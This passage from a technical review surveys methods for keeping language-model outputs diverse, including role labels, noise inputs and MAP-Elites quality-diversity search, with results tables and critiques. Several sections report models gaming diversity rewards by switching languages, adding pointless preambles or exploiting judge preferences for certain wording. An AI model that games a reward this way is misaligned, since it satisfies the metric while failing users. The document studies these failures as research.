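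All of these methods try to spread one distribution over many answers. Another approach is to put a label in the prompt, so that the model can concentrate on a different answer for each label. For example, a model might compare time to a river when the label is 1, to a thief when it is 2, and so on up to 6. The model almost always gives the same answer for a given label, so the tendency of reward training to settle on one answer does little harm. A user gets variety by changing the label. Labels can even give more variety than sampling from six equally likely metaphors, because six independent draws contain only about four different metaphors on average, while six labels give all six.

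*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which uses almost empty labels of the form "You are role 1". During training, each of six roles answers the same prompt. Every answer earns a quality reward. If it passes a quality threshold, it also earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. The developers set the threshold for each prompt using five answers from the original model. Each role's reward depends on what the others write, which encourages the roles to specialise. For ordinary use, the label is left out.

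The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Embedding distance and the Vendi score are measured on held-out prompts from Infinity-Chat, the collection used in the Hivemind survey. The last column shows the model's average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no role assigned.

| Training | Embedding distance | Vendi score | NoveltyBench quality | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning off | 0.132 | 1.83 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
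| DARLING, reasoning off | 0.203 | 2.33 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| DivPO, reasoning off | 0.274 | 2.86 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MoDA, reasoning off | 0.482 | 4.40 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| None, reasoning on | 0.136 | 1.85 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| MoDA, reasoning on | 0.909 | 9.04 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

With reasoning off, MoDA has the best figures in every column. With reasoning on, its distance of 0.909 looks too high. It corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to different requests. The two teams used different embedding models, but answers this far apart have probably stopped addressing the question, and quality on NoveltyBench fell. The general tests cannot detect this problem because they measure the model without its roles.

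MoDA also failed to transfer to one task, proposing a future scientific paper from earlier ones. Its distance there was 0.176, compared with 0.155 for the original model. The gains on other tasks required training, since MoDA's distance was 77% higher than that of the original model given the same role prompts. Training on quality alone produced less variety than giving the original model those prompts.

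*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* uses tags that describe content, such as a topic, a location or a character. The researchers trained models from scratch on documents with these tags before each passage, so the models learned to write varied tags. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers that also had tags, but excluded the tags from the loss. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model how to write about a subject without directly changing how often it chose each subject. After training, the model writes its own tags and then the answer.

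For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of the story labels was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after fine-tuning with tags, so the tags recovered about 85% of the lost entropy. General test scores were nearly identical, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. When the model trained with tags was used without them, entropy was only 7.01. The test suits the method because some of the measured headings, such as location and character name, overlap with what the tags specify. The method also requires tagged pretraining, so anyone starting from a finished model can't use it. It addresses the loss of variety caused by narrow fine-tuning data, not by optimizing for a reward, so it is unclear how well the tags would work after later reinforcement learning.

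### Random noise as a label

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, replace the label with random noise. They collect candidate answers from several teacher models and select a varied set of good ones for each prompt. During supervised fine-tuning, they add random numbers to the model's internal representation of special tokens, which mark the conversation's format. They argue that the model learns to use the noise to select an answer, so that new noise produces a different one.

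The training objective favours ignoring the noise, because training draws the noise independently of the answer that the model has to learn. They overlook this when they say that a model which commits to one answer for each noise pattern has the same expected loss as a model that ignores the noise. With four equally frequent answers, a model that ignores the noise and gives each one 25% has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. A model that uses the noise to pick one answer, then gives it 97% and each of the others 1%, has an expected loss of 3.46.

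The results for Qwen2.5-7B on story prompts fit this criticism. Diversity is the average embedding distance times 100, and AI judges used a rubric to score quality out of 100.

| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| GEM (fine-tuning that preserves entropy) | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |
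| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM with randomly selected training answers | 36.8 | 42.2 |

Removing the noise lowered diversity by only 1.3 points, so the varied training answers explain most of the gain. But the noise raised quality by 9 points, which the idea of a selector does not explain. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller effects on quality. PRISM still supports the suggestion from the Olmo 3 experiment that fine-tuning on more varied examples preserves more variety.

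### Earning the bonus cheaply

A diversity bonus rewards whatever its measure counts as different. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word runs that appear in no other answer. In mathematics, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt score fell to 22.5%, below plain GRPO's 23.4%. In chat, AI judges rated the word-run version as highly as DARLING, but it gave 3.59 different answers instead of 5.49.

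Measuring diversity by meaning makes the reward harder to exploit but doesn't prevent it. MoDA needs explicit penalties for length, changing language and mentioning its role, and a version trained on the diversity reward alone lost nearly all its accuracy when it used its roles. Even with the penalties, a GLM-4-9B model trained with MoDA opened its answers with pointless preambles. The quality threshold didn't stop this because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Deleting the preambles raised quality on NoveltyBench from 2.7 to 3.3, still below the original model's 4.1.

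DARLING's classifier has a similar weakness. In one example, the user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, without a long explanation. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons. Naming three shops is an improvement, but Li and colleagues also count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, even though the user had asked for no long explanation.

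Human judgements of the finished answers would be the best check, and Chung and colleagues provide the main example among these trials. Five of the study's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries, so differences in wording could not influence them.

| Judgement | Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
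| More diverse set | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |
| Set with the best story | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% (not significant) |

The comparison with GPT-4o shows a difference in substance that readers can see, but some of it must come from training on Reddit stories, which GPT-4o did not share. The comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weighting, but evaluators hardly agreed about diversity there, with an agreement score of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The quality question also favours varied sets, since a set can win with one excellent story and three poor ones.

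Some of the variety may have come from stories straying from the prompt. One prompt was the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four GPT-4o stories were about someone struggling with new authority. Two of the four stories from the weighted model had no ruler, and one of those was about a family that hunts sea spirits.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* raises the opposite problem, that a model may vary only what a metric detects. The paper examines stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, and finds that both still collapsed in a model tuned with methods meant to preserve diversity. It criticises earlier work for measuring diversity by wording and embeddings, as most of these trials did. MoDA's published samples include a small example of the problem. Asked six times for a well-received book, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every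 time. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night".

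## Search experiments that keep a collection of good answers

Quality-diversity search collects varied answers outside the model, whereas diversity bonuses in preference tuning are meant to make the model's own answers more varied. The search sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best one found in each category, so an excellent answer in one can't displace a good answer in another.

### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

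The idea comes from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and alter promising candidates. Most favour the highest-scoring candidates, so they can get stuck when the route to the best solution passes through poor ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, introduced in 2008, ignores the score and selects candidates only for being different from earlier ones. The review chapter *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual measure of novelty as a candidate's average distance from its nearest neighbours.

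Selecting for novelty alone can also reward useless behaviour. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley made candidates compete on performance as well, but only against similar candidates. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain this restriction in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* by noting that a single race between bacteria and bears would never identify the fastest bacterium.

Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simpler. The user supplies a quality score and a descriptor, which measures the features that should vary, such as a story's genre and ending. Dividing each feature into ranges or labels creates a grid of categories, called cells. The archive stores at most one candidate per cell, and the search runs as follows:

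1. Generate some random candidates and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random and make an altered copy.
3. Calculate the copy's quality score and descriptor.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, store the copy. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the copy scores higher.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

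Coverage is the share of cells that the search fills, and the QD-score is the sum of the quality scores in the archive. For example, if a user divides metaphors for time into six categories and a model proposes five candidates, coverage is the share of the six categories that those candidates fill.

| Candidate | Category | Quality | In the final archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River that carries us all | Flowing things | 0.90 | Yes |
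| River with no bridge back | Flowing things | 0.88 | No |
| Tide that takes the sandcastle | Flowing things | 0.87 | No |
| Thief | Criminals | 0.70 | Yes |
| Tailor who only takes in | Craftspeople | 0.60 | Yes |

Keeping the three highest scores would give three metaphors from one category. The archive keeps the candidates that score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, so it fills three of the six cells and has a QD-score of 2.20. Six poor metaphors averaging 0.37 would have about the same QD-score, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the coverage.

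In Mouret and Clune's main test, on small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, novelty search with local competition or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found better single solutions, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for those. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary. They traced the ancestry of four stored solutions and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. A mediocre solution in one cell can therefore lead to an excellent one in another.

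### Language models as writers and judges

No formula can measure how good a story is or how close it is to horror. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, therefore used language models for every part of the search. To make an altered copy, they put a few texts from the archive in a prompt and had a model write another of the same kind. They then asked a judge model whether the new text was a good one on the requested topic, and calculated the quality score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They used a similar question, such as whether a story was romance or horror, to determine the text's category.

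One task was to write opinions about eating plant-based food, with categories running from negative to positive. The others were to write stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre, ending or both. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations and had a higher QD-score than the four baselines in every task. Two baselines sampled from a prompt with three handwritten examples, one in fixed order and the other in shuffled order. The third drew its examples from a growing pool of outputs, and the fourth used only the 100 highest-scoring texts.

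The same judge guided the search and measured these results, so human ratings are a better test. Co-authors and colleagues rated five texts per method in each of three tasks, without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5 and assigned categories themselves. The human QD-score combines the quality ratings across the categories the raters recognised.

| Method | Human QD-score | Human quality rating |
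|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Highest-scoring texts as examples | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Growing pool | 0.606 | 3.30 |

The search and the fixed prompt were nearly tied, and raters thought the fixed prompt's texts were better written. The raters saw the best texts from different parts of the grid for every method, including the baselines. Sampling many ordinary answers and sorting them may therefore be nearly as good as evolving them, although fifteen texts per method are too few to be sure.

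In a poetry task, GPT-4 wrote, classified and rated the poems. The grid had five forms and five tones, and ratings went up to 10, so the highest possible QD-score was 250. After 200 poems, the search scored 130, compared with 99 for repeatedly rewriting one poem and 76 for writing unrelated poems. But when the researchers named a target form and tone at each step, the search only matched the baseline of requesting a new poem in a random form and tone.

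Mouret and Clune had anticipated this, writing that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if a user can directly produce a candidate for any chosen cell. An engineer may have to simulate a robot to learn how much energy it uses, but a language model can write a gloomy limerick on request. Search should therefore be more useful for features that are hard to request, such as how a program behaves when it runs. Bradley and colleagues still see a use for evolving poems, because rewriting can carry imagery from one poem to the next.

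In *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) put target features in the prompt even for numerical problems. They show the model a sample of the archive, with each solution's score and features, and ask it for a solution that fits a chosen cell and scores about 20% above the best example. In most tests on mathematical functions and simulated robots, this worked better than MAP-Elites.

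### Categories learned from people

People can often tell that two images differ without being able to name the feature that separates them. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the categories from such judgements. An evaluator sees three candidates and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. A small model converts each candidate into a few numbers, which become the axes of the grid. If the evaluator picks the second candidate, training minimises

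max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3)),

where D is the distance between two candidates and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the third candidate is farther from the first than the second is, by at least m. As the search finds better candidates, the researchers collect new judgements and update the axes. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) propose a similar method in *Diversity from Human Feedback*.

Ding and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm and a maze, with simulated judgements based on the robot's position. In the maze, all the solutions found during the search, taken together, had a QD-score of 42.0, almost equal to the 42.7 of a search that used the true positions. But the solutions left in the final archive scored only 22.5, about the same as with categories learned without judgements. The search had found most of the useful variety, but the learned categories did not preserve it.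 The method did better with the arm, where the final archive scored 56.4, compared with 74.8 for true positions and at most 18.3 for categories learned without judgements.

For images, a model trained on human similarity judgements replaced the evaluators. The baseline generated the same number of images and kept those that best matched the prompt. In a blind study, 50 participants preferred the quality-diversity images in 58.4% of choices and the baseline's in 31.9%. They judged the quality-diversity images more diverse in 66.7% of choices and the baseline's in 24.8%. These are the clearest human results in favour of quality-diversity search, but Ding and colleagues did not test the method on text.

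### Evolving the prompt

A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, evolve these numbers for eight artificial tokens placed before the request and leave the model unchanged. Their archive stores each answer with the numbers that produced it. The method creates new prompts by changing the numbers at random, mixing two stored prompts, or aiming for a thinly filled part of the grid. Before making a targeted change, it tries eight small changes to see how each affects the answer's features.

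The grid combines sentence embeddings with measured features. The measured features are length, complexity and programming style for code, and sentiment, formality and readability for stories. The table gives results for Llama-3-70B with a budget of 500 evaluations.

| Method | Code: coverage | Code: QD-score | Stories: coverage | Stories: QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 19% | 14.2 | 26% | 36.4 |
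| Bradley and colleagues' method | 28% | 18.6 | 37% | 44.8 |
| Evolved prompts | 41% | 26.3 | 52% | 63.3 |

The code results partly reflect how easily programs enter the archive. A program's quality is 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, but an empty cell accepts either, so coverage counts many failing programs. With 1,024 cells, 41% coverage means about 420 stored programs. If the QD-score is a percentage of the maximum, about 270 of them pass. If it is a plain sum, which is how Guo and colleagues define it, only about 26 do.

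Even working programs can differ in ways that a user would not want. In one example, four programs find the elements that two lists share, and all of them pass the tests. For the lists [1, 1] and [1], two of the programs return 1 once and the other two return it twice, so the programs differ in what they compute as well as how they compute it.

### Turning an archive into training data

Evolving a new archive for every request would be slow, so some researchers use an archive to train a model. A model that perfectly copied the archive of metaphors would use the tailor metaphor a third of the time, although that metaphor scored only 0.60.

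The cells can also supply labels. In *Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models*, Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites to create building layouts and turned each layout's position in the grid into a description such as "many parks". They then fine-tuned a small language model on the layouts and their descriptions. Their ordinary layout generator produced mostly average designs and few extreme ones. They report that the model needed the MAP-Elites data to follow descriptions closely.

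Guo and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 500 programs from an archive. The model then solved 68.2% of held-out problems, compared with 63.0% after training on programs from Bradley and colleagues' method. The difference is 5.2 percentage points, or 8.3% in relative terms, the figure given in the abstract. The two sets may also have differed in how many programs worked, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

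*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves the training problems instead of the answers. Its archive sorts school mathematics problems by setting, such as economic or scientific, and scores each by p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. The score is zero for a problem the model always or never solves, and highest for one it solves half the time. The score suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical rewards.

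The model being trained also rewrites the problems. One original problem is to work out how long a fog bank takes to cross a city. The model can change the setting to a scientific experiment, add an irrelevant sentence, or make the fog slow down, which changes the answer. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning draws problems from the archive, favouring recent ones with high scores. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. P1 and P2 are school problems with one or two added clauses, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

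| Training | P1 | P2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Random problems from templates | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Archive of template problems, no rewriting | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| Archive with new settings | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Archive with all kinds of rewriting | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

An archive of template problems did not help, so the improvement depended on rewriting. Röpke and colleagues did not test rewriting without the categories, so the grid may have contributed little. On MATH-500, the gain over the original model is well within the margin of error. They also measured accuracy, but not whether the model used more solution methods. *EliteReplay* (2026) applies quality-diversity search more directly to this problem, aiming to preserve diverse solutions during reinforcement learning.

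According to a check by GPT-5 mini, 22% of the rewritten problems were invalid when the original model changed only the setting, and 44% when it used all kinds of rewriting. After training, both figures were about 36%. High-scoring problems were less likely to be invalid with the original model, but more likely with the trained models. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has trouble writing new problems that are both valid and hard enough for it. The score can't reliably filter out invalid problems, because a problem with a wrong stored answer gets the highest possible score if the model gives that wrong answer half the time.

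### Whether this escapes the scalar

An archive avoids one limit of scoring each answer separately. Its QD-score is a single number, but it scores the whole set, so a second river metaphor adds nothing unless it is better than the first. The proof that no per-answer score can favour a mixture therefore doesn't apply to the QD-score.

Within each cell, however, the archive keeps only the answer with the highest score. It discards a metaphor that scored 0.88 in favor of one that scored 0.90, even though the two may be equally good. If the judge has the typicality bias found in human raters, each cell will tend to keep a familiar answer, such as the most conventional horror story.

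The categories do limit the damage. The search never compares answers in different cells, so a judge that prefers secular condolences to religious ones can't eliminate the religious ones if they have their own cell. Within a cell, the search uses only the order of the scores, whereas under a weak KL penalty the size of a small lead can determine how much probability the lower-scoring answer keeps.

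This protection covers only the features that someone chose. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. An archive sorted by genre and ending could contain a hundred stories, all with a hero called Elias. Adding features quickly becomes impractical, because five features with ten ranges each make 100,000 cells.

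Some systems do not use a fixed grid. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours and decides whether it is new. The archive kept growing, but its average embedding distance changed little after about 100 evaluations. The researchers suggest that later entries were distinct but lay within the range already covered. This is plausible because average distance is insensitive to extra modes.

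### Cost, weak entries and judging errors

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. With language models, each evaluation takes several calls. Bradley and colleagues' search used one call to write a text, one to rate it and at least one to classify it, or about 6,000 calls for one story request. Guo and colleagues report 590 calls for their 500 evaluations, but they also say that 35% of the steps were targeted changes that each needed nine extra calls, which would add about 1,575. Their claim of 44% more QD-score per dollar than ordinary sampling is therefore doubtful.

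A small search budget leaves many weak entries in the collection. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for programs that define what an agent observes and how it earns rewards. Each run tested 30 candidates and filled 15 to 20 cells, so at least half entered an empty cell without competition. A minimum quality score would remove the worst of them, but it makes sense to apply it only when the search ends, since a weak candidate may lead to a better one in another cell.

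Classification errors can inflate an archive's scores and keep out correctly classified answers. In Bradley and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with a human about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two humans agreed with each other. Suppose a judge wrongly puts the 0.88 river metaphor in one of the three empty categories. Coverage rises to four out of six and the QD-score to 3.08, although the collection has gained no new kind of metaphor. The archive would then reject a genuine member of that category with a score of 0.80.

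Errors in quality scores accumulate because each cell keeps its highest-scoring answer. If a hundred equally good answers compete for a cell, and random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's score will be about 0.13 too high on average. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each stored answer three times and using the median. Repeated scoring can't correct a consistent error, and Bradley and colleagues suspect that their search found one. The judge's scores generally rose with human ratings, but scores between 0.995 and 1 showed no such relationship, possibly because the search had found wording that the judge rated more highly than readers did.
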